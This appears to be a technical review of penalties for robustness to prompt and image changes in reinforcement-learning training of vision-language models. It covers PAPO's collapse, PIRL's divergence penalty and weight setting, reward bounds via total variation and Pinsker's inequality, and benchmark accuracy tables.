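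A robustness penalty cannot fall below zero, but PAPO's bonus has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without making better use of the image. With γ at 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed to an average of 34.4%. The larger model collapsed at 0.02 unless training included an extra safeguard. Its responses often began sensibly and then filled with unrelated words and numbers, and the divergence varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with GRPO. Entropy under both the full and the masked image rose with the collapse.

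Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse by penalising the entropy of both outputs, which gave the best accuracy of the remedies they tried. A larger reference penalty also prevented it, while penalising the entropy under the masked image alone only delayed it.

PAPO's divergence estimate may add to the instability. The paper gives the estimate as r − ln r − 1, where r is the response's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. For responses sampled with the full image, the usual k3 estimate is 1/r + ln r − 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and masking the image lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.01. The true divergence is 3.8 nats, but the printed formula averages 76. Code that followed the printed formula would give a huge bonus to responses that are almost impossible without the image. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

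*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar bonus only to tokens that report evidence from a particular kind of input. Its analysis splits the bonus into the information those tokens carry about the hidden input and an error term, which grows if the model's predictions for the masked input become unrealistic. The paper argues that training cannot easily inflate the error, because the same weights produce the predictions with and without the mask, and distorting one set would damage the other. PAPO also uses the same weights for both sets of predictions, and its collapses show that this damage does not always stop training from inflating the error, at least when the bonus covers every token.

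A bonus for responding differently when a picture is missing could make a model too sensitive to irrelevant pictures. To test this, Wang and colleagues added pure-noise images to text-only questions. PAPO, which uses the bonus, scored 40.7% against GRPO's 39.3% on the smaller model and 50.6% against 50.8% on the larger one, so the bonus did not make the models noticeably easier to distract.

PAPO has also been combined with NoisyRollout, which trains on responses written from moderately distorted images to encourage robustness to changes that preserve the answer. On the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 50.6% with NoisyRollout alone, 49.9% with PAPO alone and 51.9% with both. A single training run can therefore encourage stability under one kind of image change and sensitivity to another. NoisyRollout has no divergence penalty, so the result does not show how PAPO's bonus would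 interact with one.

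## Adding the penalty to the policy objective and setting its weight

Equation 10 of the PIRL paper combines the GRPO loss and the robustness penalty. In words, it is

minimise  average over questions of [ GRPO loss on perturbed prompt + λ · robustness penalty ]

The clean prompt appears only in the second term, so no response to it ever earns a reward.

### One training step

Tang and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm. With their settings it runs as follows:

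1. Draw a batch of questions with their reference answers, and put each question into one of five templates. The result is the clean prompt.
2. Save the current policy as the old policy.
3. For each clean prompt, search for a shift to the instruction's embeddings that lowers the expected reward.
4. Freeze the shift. Later gradients do not pass back through the search.
5. Sample 16 responses to each perturbed prompt from the old policy.
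6. Score the responses and compute their advantages.
7. Compute the clipped GRPO loss on the perturbed prompt and the divergence from the clean prompt's predictions. Add λ times the divergence to the loss and update the weights.
8. Repeat step 7 until the policy has had four updates, then return to step 1.

In step 7, the GRPO ratio compares the current and old policies on the same perturbed prompt. PIRL therefore avoids the distortion that Raileanu and colleagues found when the numerator and denominator of PPO's ratio use different versions of an input.

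The logged loss is a poor measure of the balance between the reward term and the penalty. At the first update every probability ratio is 1, so each response contributes its own advantage, and these average to about zero. The penalty then makes up nearly all of the logged loss, even though the reward term has a substantial gradient. To see which term dominates, a developer has to compare the sizes of their gradients.

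Tang and colleagues set the reference penalty to zero in PIRL and rely on clipping to restrain the policy. They clip the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28, which leaves more room to raise a token's probability than to lower it, but they do not claim that this sets a hard limit. Clipping applies only to the reward term, so the penalty on divergence between clean and perturbed outputs can keep changing a token's probability after the ratio has left this range. A separate cap on gradient size still limits each update.

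PIRL also changes how GRPO computes advantages. It standardises the correctness and entailment scores separately within each group, adds them with a weight, standardises the sums across the batch and clips the results to between −5 and 5. For example, suppose four correct responses have entailment scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Their correctness scores are equal, so they contribute nothing, but their standardised entailment scores are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The entailment reward therefore still affects training on questions that the model always gets right, where it favours responses that the entailment model scores higher. Standardising also removes the factor of 0.01 that makes entailment a minor part of the reward. The weight used to add the two standardised scores replaces that factor, but the paper's list of settings does not include its value.

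### What moves the clean anchor

SA-PPO and DrAC compute the reward objective on clean inputs and use altered inputs only in the penalty. PIRL computes the reward objective on altered inputs and uses clean inputs only in the penalty, so its output on clean prompts changes only because the model processes both prompts with the same weights.

This hardly matters on easy questions, because the search barely shifts the embeddings. The perturbed and clean prompts are then nearly identical, so rewarding one in effect rewards the other. On harder questions, the effect on the clean prompt depends on how closely the two prompts' gradients align.

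*Wrong the Same Way* gives the general formula for training by exact gradient steps. The rewards on every training prompt affect how likely a response to one prompt becomes, and each prompt's effect is weighted by the overlap between its gradients and those of the response. In the paper's experiments, a small network learned 64 multiplication questions from a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, 2.5% of the probability on rewarded responses was on wrong ones after training. When all 64 questions shared the same wrong answer, this rose to 16.0%, although runs varied widely. Sharing made little difference when the network was replaced by a version with separate parameters for each question. The reward on one prompt can therefore change the output on another, which is how PIRL's clean output can improve without receiving any reward.

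A simplified model shows how the penalty also moves the anchor. It has two possible answers, 84 and 74, and 84's raw-score lead over 74 is linear in the weights. The overlap between the two prompts' gradients is c, so an update that raises the lead by 1 under the perturbed prompt raises it by c under the clean one. This overlap is about 0 for unrelated prompts and 1 for identical ones.

Each penalty update moves the perturbed lead towards the clean lead, but the clean lead moves c times as far in the same direction. The gap shrinks by only 1 − c of each move, so the perturbed lead has to travel

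distance until the two meet = starting gap / (1 − c)

Suppose the model answers 84 with probability 0.6 after the clean prompt and 0.5 after the perturbed one, which gives log-odds of about 0.41 and 0. With an overlap of 0.9, each update moves the clean log-odds 0.9 times as far as the perturbed log-odds, so the perturbed log-odds rise by about 4.1 before the two match. Both prompts then give 84 with probability 0.98. If the clean probability starts at 0.4 instead, both end at about 0.02. Given enough updates, the penalty alone therefore pushes both probabilities far in whichever direction the clean one initially differed from the perturbed one.

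A real network is nonlinear and is also trained on the reward, so these figures illustrate the direction of movement but not its size.

A developer could constrain the anchor by sampling some of the responses from clean prompts and rewarding them directly. This would either require generating more responses or leave fewer for the perturbed prompts.

### The trade against reward

The cost of the penalty is easiest to calculate with the anchor held fixed. Consider a question with one right and one wrong answer. The model gives the right answer with probability p after the clean prompt and q after the perturbed one, and a right answer earns 1. Training then maximises

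q − λ · KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). At the maximum, a tiny increase in q adds exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 = λ · [ ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(1/λ)

The odds of a right answer on the perturbed prompt are the anchor's odds multiplied by exp(1/λ). *Wrong the Same Way* states the general form of this result for the reference penalty, where the reference model replaces the clean output. The table gives q for three anchors.

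| λ | Factor exp(1/λ) | q if p = 0.9 | q if p = 0.2 | q if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The penalty does little harm when the anchor is good, since even λ = 10 leaves q at 0.91. If the anchor is bad, a strong penalty makes the policy reproduce its errors. For example, if the clean prompt leads to the right answer only 20% of the time, λ = 10 keeps the perturbed prompt's rate at 22%, although reward alone would push it towards 100%. The right answer becomes the more likely one only if λ is below 0.72. For an anchor that is right 1% of the time, λ has to be below 0.22.

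The direction of the divergence matters most when the penalty is weak. With the clean distribution as the first argument, p = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, q reaches only 0.92, because that direction heavily penalises assigning low probability to an answer that is likely under the clean prompt.

In the linear model, the reward raises the perturbed lead until it exceeds the clean lead by 1/λ. If the anchor moves with an overlap of 0.9, the clean lead rises by 0.9 times as much as the perturbed lead. The perturbed lead then has to rise ten times as far as it would with a fixed anchor before training stops. When both prompts start at an accuracy of 0.2 and λ is 10, the perturbed prompt ends at 0.40 instead of 0.22. The fixed-anchor table therefore overstates how much the penalty limits accuracy on the perturbed prompt when the two prompts start out equally accurate.

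It understates the harm when the perturbed prompt starts out better. If the clean prompt gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and the perturbed one with probability 0.6, their log-odds differ by 1.79, so the penalty outweighs the reward for any λ above 1/1.79, or about 0.56. At λ = 1, a fixed anchor would lower the perturbed prompt's probability from 0.60 to 0.40. With an overlap of 0.9, both probabilities would eventually fall almost to zero, because the anchor also falls as the perturbed output approaches it.

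PIRL's adversary makes this case less common because it searches for instructions that lower the reward. Ordinary paraphrases don't have this effect, because models sometimes answer correctly only after a paraphrase, as Faghih and colleagues found.

The values of λ in the table do not carry over directly to GRPO. Yao and colleagues point out that its normalisation rescales the gradient of the reward but not that of a divergence in the loss. At a success rate of 20%, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing by this multiplies the reward's gradient by 2.5, so λ = 1 has the effect of λ = 0.4. At a success rate of 99%, λ = 1 has the effect of about λ = 0.1. PIRL then rescales the advantages again across the batch, which further changes the balance between the reward and the divergence.

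Response length does not change the relative weight of the GRPO loss and the penalty in the same way. PIRL averages both over a response's tokens, so a longer response reduces the answer token's contribution to each by the same proportion.

Tang and colleagues chose λ = 1.0 after small manual trials on exam questions, and their settings list no other value for the medical and legal models. They do not report how accuracy varied with λ, so PIRL has no published equivalent of the TRADES table showing accuracy at different values of β.

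### Exploration, computation and trivial answers

The closed-form result assumes that the expected reward is known exactly, but GRPO gets information about an answer only when that answer is sampled. Suppose the model tries an unusual method 30% of the time under the perturbed prompt but 1% of the time under the clean one. A group of 16 responses will almost always include the method under the perturbed prompt, but only about 15% of the time under the clean one. If no other method works, a penalty that makes the model copy its clean behaviour leaves most groups with no correct response, and in those groups the correctness score does not favour the method. A strong penalty can therefore prevent the model from sampling the correct responses that would show the anchor is wrong.

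There is little direct evidence on whether the penalty reduces exploration. On three medical benchmarks, Tang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. PIRL solved about as many questions as the untrained model and slightly more than GRPO. These results show no sign of reduced exploration, but they reflect the whole method rather than the penalty alone.

Like R3F, the penalty also adds one forward pass to each update, which increases the update's computation by about a third. Without the stop-gradient, each update would also need a second backward pass, and its computation would double.

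A reference penalty also needs an extra forward pass, but its model never changes, so training code can compute the reference predictions once per batch. The clean anchor changes with every update, so PIRL has to recompute it each time. However, PIRL does not have to store a frozen copy of the model, which would take 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

The adversary's search probably takes more time than the penalty. PIRL generates 32 responses per question, including those for the search, while plain GRPO generates 16. The reported increase in total time is only 25%, so generation must take no more than about a quarter of plain GRPO's time, assuming both methods reuse each batch for the same number of updates. The overhead would be higher in a set-up that spends most of its time generating text.

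A policy that gives the same refusal to every question has a robustness penalty of zero. Whether it scores better than a useful policy depends on λ. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability 0.95 on the clean prompt and 0.70 on the perturbed one, a divergence of 0.32 nats. At λ = 1 its objective is 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38, while the refusing policy scores 0. At λ = 3 its objective is −0.27, so the refusing policy scores higher.

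A model that is right 95% of the time on both prompts would still score higher than the refusal at any λ, and with a fixed anchor the gradient points towards that model. The danger is greater when the reward barely distinguishes a useful answer from a generic one. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes such training, where a model learns to give equally informative answers to equivalent prompts, and argues that the reference penalty keeps the model from drifting towards generic responses as its answers become more uniform. PIRL has no reference penalty and relies on its verifier to give generic responses a low score.

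### Learning the penalty weight

A fixed λ has to suit both the start of training, when the policy may be fragile, and the end, when it may need less correction. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a limit on the reward that an attack may remove. Training maximises ordinary reward subject to that limit, and λ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a price that rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when it meets it:

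new λ = max( 0, λ + step size · (estimated loss under attack − tolerated loss) )

The tolerated loss is a fraction of the policy's current reward. If that reward is 4,000 and the tolerance is 20%, the limit is 800. An estimated loss of 1,200 exceeds the limit by 400, so with a step size of 0.0001, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.04. If the estimate then falls to 600, which is 200 below the limit, λ drops by 0.02.

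Andam and colleagues estimate the loss from an upper bound that contains the divergence between the policy's actions on true and altered observations, rather than measuring it by running an attack during training. They also rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the reward's, so λ = 1 gives the two equal influence on the update. This removes the dependence on scale that makes λ hard to interpret in PIRL.

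The experiments used three simulated walking robots rather than language models, and each robot's policy network had two layers of 64 units. For every method and robot, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers from three families that alter the robot's observations. The table compares fixed and learned weights for two penalties. SA is the penalty from SA-PPO. Radial + SA also trains the policy to earn reward under the worst action probabilities that the permitted perturbations could cause. "Attacked" is the lowest reward across the three families, and each reward is the average of the middle half of the runs.

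| Robot | Penalty | Fixed λ, no attack | Fixed λ, attacked | Learned λ, no attack | Learned λ, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | SA | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| Hopper | Radial + SA | 2,877 | 1,054 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
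| Walker2d | Radial + SA | 4,588 | 3,977 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

Learning the weight raised the reward under attack in four of the six comparisons. The largest gain was on Walker2d, where the SA policy with a fixed weight lost nearly all of its reward under attack. On Hopper, learning the SA weight reduced the clean reward by more than a third and did not improve the reward under attack. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 1,000 in several cases.

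Another version required that the worst-case reward never fall from one update to the next. On Walker2d, its reward under attack was 1,603, compared with 4,444 for the comparable method with a fixed weight. So the benefit depends on the limit the developer sets as well as on letting λ change.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning λ. The fixed-weight methods increased the size of the training perturbations gradually, while the learned-weight methods used the full size from the start. Only the learned-weight methods rescaled the gradients. A fixed λ with rescaled gradients might have produced some of the same gains.

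Learning the weight still required tuning. Andam and colleagues searched over four fixed values of λ for SA. For the learned version, they searched over the multiplier's step size and an upper cap on λ, and compared tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%. The table shows the reward of SA with a learned weight under one of the three attack families.

| Robot | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 20% | Tolerance 50% |
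|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |

The best tolerance differs for each robot, and the figures in the main comparison match the best result in each row. A developer who had to choose a single tolerance in advance would have got lower figures. Andam and colleagues recommend 20% as the most consistent choice across both penalties.

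The tolerance did not predict the final loss either. The HalfCheetah policy had a tolerance of 50% and lost about 4% of its reward under the worst attack, while the Walker2d policy had a tolerance of 10% and lost 33%. This is partly because the limit applies to an estimate made during training, and the attacks came afterwards. The estimate multiplies the divergence by a constant that can be very large, so it could exceed the tolerance for most of a run. λ would then rise to its cap and stay there, acting as a fixed weight. The paper reports how rewards changed during training but not how λ did.

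Training with SA took 2.5 hours with a learned weight and 2.2 hours with a fixed one. Most of this small difference came from the gradient rescaling.

A version for language models could put the limit on the robustness gap, so that λ rises whenever perturbed accuracy falls more than, say, 2 points below clean accuracy. PIRL would have to generate clean responses to measure the gap, and the measurement would be noisy. With 200 questions, 16 responses to each version of a question and accuracy near 50%, the sampling error in the gap is about 1.25 points, so λ would often change because of noise.

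Limiting the divergence itself would take less computation, because training already calculates it, but the limit would apply regardless of which output is correct. If the model began to answer correctly on the perturbed prompt while still answering wrongly on the clean one, the divergence would grow, λ would rise, and the penalty would push the model more strongly towards the wrong answers.

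## What a small divergence guarantees about reward

A limit on the divergence protects accuracy only if a small divergence also means a small loss of reward. Two standard inequalities prove this for a single decision. The guarantee weakens quickly when a policy makes many decisions in a row, and a language model makes one for every token.

### One prompt and two answers

The proof uses total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose the model answers 84 with probability 0.9 after the clean pens question and 0.6 after the perturbed one, and otherwise answers 74. Each answer's probability changes by 0.3, so TV is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

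The first inequality is

difference in expected reward ≤ (highest reward − lowest reward) · TV

Turning one distribution into the other means moving a share of the probability equal to TV from some outcomes to others. The reward on that share changes by at most the full reward range, so the expected rewards differ by at most TV times that range. If 84 earns 1 and 74 earns 0, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, and their difference of 0.3 equals the limit.

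The second is Pinsker's inequality, which links TV to the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation is the same in both directions, so either direction of the KL gives a valid bound. The perturbed-first divergence of 0.311 nats gives a bound of about 0.39, and the clean-first divergence of 0.226 nats gives one of about 0.34. Both are somewhat above the true difference of 0.3.

The bound grows with the square root of the divergence, so halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound guarantees a loss of at most one percentage point only if the divergence is 0.0002 nats or less. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and gives no information.

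The bound also depends on the reward's range. PIRL's main reward runs from −1 to +1, a range of 2, so the bounds double to 0.79 and 0.67. The true loss in the example is still 0.3, but the inequality must also hold for perturbations that make correct answers unreadable.

### Many decisions in a row

When an adversary alters a robot's observations, a wrong action can cost reward at once and also lead to worse states later. Andam and colleagues bound the total loss:

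reward without attack − reward under the worst attack ≤ [ 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)² ] · average TV

Here γ is the discount factor, and max|R| is the largest reward or penalty in one step. TV measures the difference between the policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on the worst permitted alteration of it, averaged over the states the robot visits when not under attack. When γ is 0.99, 1 / (1 − γ) is 100, roughly the number of steps that matter to the total reward. This factor is squared because a wrong action can occur at any of those steps and affect the reward at all later ones.

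Zhang and colleagues' 2020 SA-PPO paper gave a similar bound with the constant 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · max|R|. Andam and colleagues say this constant is incorrect because the derivation left out a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in the first term. The 2020 constant is 1% too small at γ = 0.99 and 25% too small at γ = 0.5.

A small example supports the correction. A machine earns 1 point per step while its policy chooses the right action. A wrong action breaks the machine, and it loses 1 point at that step and every later one. With γ = 0.5, a policy that is always right has a value of 2. If an adversary makes the policy choose wrongly 1% of the time, TV is 0.01 and the value falls to about 1.921, a loss of 0.079. Multiplying TV by the 2020 constant, which is 6 here, gives a limit of 0.06, which the loss exceeds. The corrected constant is 8, which gives a valid limit of 0.08.

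When γ is 0.99, the correction matters less than the size of the constant, which is 20,000 · max|R|. An average total variation distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 200 · max|R|. That is already the most any attack could reduce the total reward, which always lies between −100 · max|R| and 100 · max|R|. For the bound to guarantee anything through Pinsker's inequality, training would have to keep the average divergence below 0.0002 nats. The attack tests on walking robots are therefore better evidence for the penalty than the bound is.

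### Why the penalty may help other methods

Andam and colleagues also use bounds of this kind to explain why adding the SA-PPO penalty (SA) improves two other robustness methods, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial trains against worst-case action probabilities, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose long-run value stays high under attack. The table shows the lowest average reward across the three families of attack.

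| Robot | Radial | Radial + SA | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL + SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,028 | 4,614 | −89 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 859 | 1,054 | 596 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 543 | 3,977 | 185 | 4,444 |

For Radial, the loss under attack is at most Radial's training term plus a constant times the average TV. Radial's term measures how harmful the worst-case actions are in the states that the robot visits without an attack. But an attack also drives the robot into other states, and the TV term accounts for the harm in those states. Reducing Radial's term alone does not control the TV term, which is a plausible reason for adding the penalty.

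The explanation for WocaR-RL is weaker. The bound again has two terms, but by an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, the first equals minus the loss under attack. The bound therefore amounts to

loss ≤ −loss + 2 · constant · average TV

which is the basic bound doubled and rearranged. It contains no new information about WocaR-RL, so the case for that combination rests on the experiments.

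### Five hundred tokens

The constant for control problems is not useful for most language-model training. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such training does not discount later tokens, so γ is 1 and 1 / (1 − γ) is infinite. The paper instead derives bounds for responses of finite length, but these bounds compare successive policies on the same prompt.

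For a clean and a perturbed prompt, it is simpler to treat the whole response as one decision and apply the single-prompt bound. By the chain rule, the total divergence is a sum over tokens, provided the prefixes are sampled from the policy under the prompt whose distribution comes first in the divergence. The table shows the result for 500-token responses and rewards from 0 to 1.

| Average KL per token (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Bound on the loss of reward |
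|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.58 (no information) |

Longer responses need even smaller divergences. At 4,096 tokens, PIRL's limit in training, the bound reaches 1 at about 0.0005 nats per token.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same square-root growth when comparing the policy in training with the one that generated the responses. If the divergence at each token is at most δ, the TV between the two policies' distributions over the prefixes before token t is at most the smaller of 1 and √((t − 1) · δ / 2).

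The guarantee is weak mainly because small differences accumulate across tokens, not because of Pinsker's inequality. Suppose each of the 500 tokens is an independent choice between two words. The two words are equally likely after the clean prompt, but the first has a probability of 52.2% after the perturbed one. The divergence is then about 0.001 nats per token, and the true TV between whole responses is about 0.38. If the first word's probability after the perturbed prompt is 57.1% instead, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per token and the true TV is about 0.89.

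Whether the reward also falls depends on where the predictions differ. If the differences affect only the phrasing, it may not fall. But in the earlier 200-token response, whose predictions differ only at the answer, the average divergence is 0.009 nats per token. The total of 1.76 nats bounds the loss of reward at 0.94, and the actual loss is 0.8. Most of the reward can therefore be lost even when the average is below 0.01 nats per token, so no bound based only on that average and the response length could rule out such a loss.

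### From whole responses to answers

The verifier checks only the final answer, so the divergence between final answers gives a more relevant bound than the divergence between full texts. The answer divergence is never larger than the text divergence, because applying the same rule to the outcomes of two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). Here the rule keeps only the final answer, so all responses that end in 84 count as one outcome.

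In the two-token example, the divergence between responses is 0.516 nats, which bounds the loss at 0.51. The divergence between answers is 0.171 nats, which bounds the loss at 0.29. The true loss is 0.175. A model can therefore answer quite consistently even when its wording varies too much for the whole-response bound to be useful.

The inequality requires the same extraction rule on both sides, so it does not apply between templates that request different answer formats. It does apply to each pair of prompts that PIRL's penalty compares, because both prompts request the same format.

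Even so, Tang and colleagues call their per-token penalty a "surrogate rather than a formal certificate" of consistent answers. The division by response length is easy to undo, since a penalty of 0.01 on a 500-token response corresponds to a sum of 5 nats. The teacher-forced prefixes are a bigger problem because a sum over one forced text can miss disagreement elsewhere. That sum is therefore not an upper limit on the divergence between responses, so we cannot use it with the data-processing inequality to bound the divergence between answers.

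### Prompts outside the training pool

Tang and colleagues state their ideal condition for a pool of equivalent prompts. Draw two prompts independently from the pool, compute the divergence between the answers that the verifier would extract, and average over all such pairs. The policy meets the condition if this average is at most ε. For KL, they prove that

average difference in expected reward between two prompts ≤ reward range · √(ε / 2)

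The proof requires a reward that depends only on the extracted answer. PIRL's entailment bonus depends on the whole response, but it is at most 0.01, so it can add no more than that to the difference.

A limit on the average divergence does not protect every prompt. Suppose the pool has five equally likely templates, and the model answers 84 with probability 0.9 under four of them and 0.6 under the fifth. Of the 25 ordered pairs, 17 have no divergence, four have 0.311 nats and four have 0.226, so the average is about 0.086. The bound on the average difference in expected reward is 0.21, and the true average is about 0.10, but a user of the fifth template gets 0.3 less than a user of any other. A guarantee for every prompt would need a limit on the largest divergence between any two templates.

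Another result from Tang and colleagues covers the mismatch between the training pool and the prompts in a test:

| test reward − pool reward | ≤ reward range · η

where η is the TV between the two distributions of prompts. If the test uses the five training templates 80% of the time, in equal shares, and a new template the other 20%, η is 0.2. With rewards from 0 to 1, the average reward can then change by at most 0.2. The policy that always writes its answer in curly braces reaches this limit if the new template requests another format.

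If none of the test prompts is in the pool, η is 1 and the bound equals the whole reward range. This is likely for questions in users' own words, since PIRL's pool has only five templates. The perturbed embeddings lower η only if they match prompts that users type. A test that drew evenly from 15 templates, including all five in the pool, would still have an η of two thirds.

This transfer bound applies to any policy, including one trained without a robustness penalty. The penalty can lower ε, the disagreement within the pool, but lowering η requires a pool closer to what users type. The bound for robots is similarly limited to alterations within the permitted set.

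A model can satisfy all of these bounds by giving the same wrong answer to every prompt. Tang and colleagues therefore warn that their transfer result does not limit how far a policy can fall short of the best one.

The inequalities limit perturbed accuracy only relative to clean accuracy. If the divergence between the answers is 0.02 nats, the two accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that answers the clean prompt correctly 90% of the time must then answer the perturbed prompt correctly at least 80% of the time. If the model is right only 5% of the time on the clean prompt, the same divergence doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on the perturbed prompt.

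## Measured effects on robustness and accuracy

The inequalities are too loose to predict how much accuracy a trained model will keep when its prompts change, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments. Tang and colleagues trained PIRL from two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about images, using separate training data for each subject.

| Subject | Training data | Tests classed as in-distribution | Tests classed as out-of-distribution |
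|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | MMK12 | MMK12 (2,000 questions), MathVista (1,000) | OlympiadBench-Physics (451) |
| Medicine | Lingshu | VQA-RAD (451), PathVQA (6,761) | GMAI-MMBench (5,000) |
| Documents | DUDE | None | DocVQA (5,349) |

The training runs were short. On exam questions, each had ten rounds of 200 prompts, with at most 50 updates per round.

Tang and colleagues compared PIRL with the untrained model, GRPO on one template and GRPO on five templates. PIRL uses the same five templates, so the five-template baseline is the fairest comparison. Any gain over that baseline must come from PIRL's other changes: a new reward, a new way of computing advantages, the adversary and the penalty.

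### The three-level reward

Ordinary GRPO gives a wrong answer and an unreadable answer the same reward, 0. PIRL's reward separates them by giving the unreadable one −1.

Suppose one of four responses is correct, two are wrong but readable, and one is unreadable. With the ordinary reward, all three failures have the same advantage, −0.58. With PIRL's levels of +1, 0 and −1 (ignoring the entailment bonus and the extra normalisation), the four advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training penalises the unreadable response most. If no response is correct, the ordinary reward gives no signal, but the three-level reward still favours readable responses over unreadable ones.

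Tang and colleagues also calculate how much of the ordinary reward's variance reflects correctness among properly formatted responses. If formatting and correctness are independent, the share is

(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f · p_c)

where p_c is the probability of a correct answer and p_f the probability of the right format. With p_c at 0.5, the share is 91% when nine in ten responses have the right format and 56% when only two in ten do. For their own reward they prove a minimum share of variance within each format group that does not depend on p_f. At PIRL's settings, however, that minimum is at most 0.0025%. They acknowledge that the constant can be loose, and the proof gives no reason to expect a practical benefit.

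This reward teaches the model to follow format instructions, which a new template also tests, so it could make the model steadier across templates even without a divergence penalty.

### Accuracy on new templates

In the template test, each question appears in a template drawn from a pool of up to 15. Tang and colleagues don't say how many of these templates appeared in the models' training. The tables give accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training seeds, first with the training template and then under template stress. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

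Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 54.9 / 54.1 | 54.9 / 54.0 | 55.3 / 55.7 |
| MathVista | 68.4 / 69.6 | 70.1 / 65.7 | 70.0 / 69.3 | 68.6 / 68.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 8.5 / 7.2 | 7.5 / 5.9 | 7.8 / 7.6 | 9.6 / 10.7 |
| VQA-RAD | 64.7 / 66.3 | 73.5 / 71.2 | 71.0 / 69.7 | 72.6 / 73.4 |
| PathVQA | 43.0 / 42.4 | 48.1 / 41.4 | 45.8 / 43.2 | 49.3 / 48.5 |
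| GMAI-MMBench | 44.8 / 42.4 | 42.1 / 39.7 | 42.2 / 40.9 | 44.8 / 42.1 |
| DocVQA | 66.8 / 67.2 | 69.1 / 66.7 | 68.9 / 68.0 | 69.5 / 69.7 |
| Average | 49.9 / 49.9 | 52.2 / 49.2 | 51.5 / 50.4 | 52.8 / 52.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | 60.3 / 59.9 | 60.5 / 60.0 | 58.7 / 57.8 | 60.9 / 60.1 |
| MathVista | 68.9 / 69.6 | 69.1 / 67.5 | 72.8 / 73.1 | 72.0 / 72.4 |
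| OlympiadBench-Physics | 25.3 / 25.7 | 27.1 / 26.0 | 21.5 / 21.5 | 27.4 / 26.3 |
| VQA-RAD | 68.1 / 68.7 | 77.2 / 76.1 | 77.4 / 76.1 | 78.8 / 79.6 |
| PathVQA | 49.1 / 49.2 | 49.9 / 48.1 | 49.8 / 47.2 | 50.0 / 49.2 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 46.0 / 46.2 | 46.2 / 44.8 | 46.2 / 44.9 | 46.3 / 43.6 |
| DocVQA | 70.3 / 71.0 | 72.7 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 72.2 | 73.1 / 73.6 |
| Average | 55.4 / 55.8 | 57.5 / 56.3 | 57.0 / 56.1 | 58.4 / 57.8 |

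Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on one template raised its average accuracy on that template by 2.3 points. On new templates, the model scored slightly lower than it had before training. When trained with PIRL instead, it kept nearly all of its gain on new templates.

The paper's headline comparison, a loss of about 3% for GRPO against at most 1% for PIRL, is for this model. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lost 1.3 points on average and PIRL lost 0.5. In their ablation, Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to 1.5 points between changes under template stress as inconclusive. By that standard, PIRL's average advantage on Qwen3-VL-8B is also inconclusive.

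PIRL's lead in robustness over the five-template baseline is also smaller than its stressed scores suggest. Under template stress, PIRL scored 2.3 points higher on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.7 points higher on Qwen3-VL-8B, but it was already 1.3 and 1.4 points ahead on the training template. It lost 1.0 and 0.4 points less accuracy than the baseline when the template changed. PIRL therefore shows no average loss of clean accuracy, but more than half of its lead under stress is a gain in accuracy unrelated to new templates.

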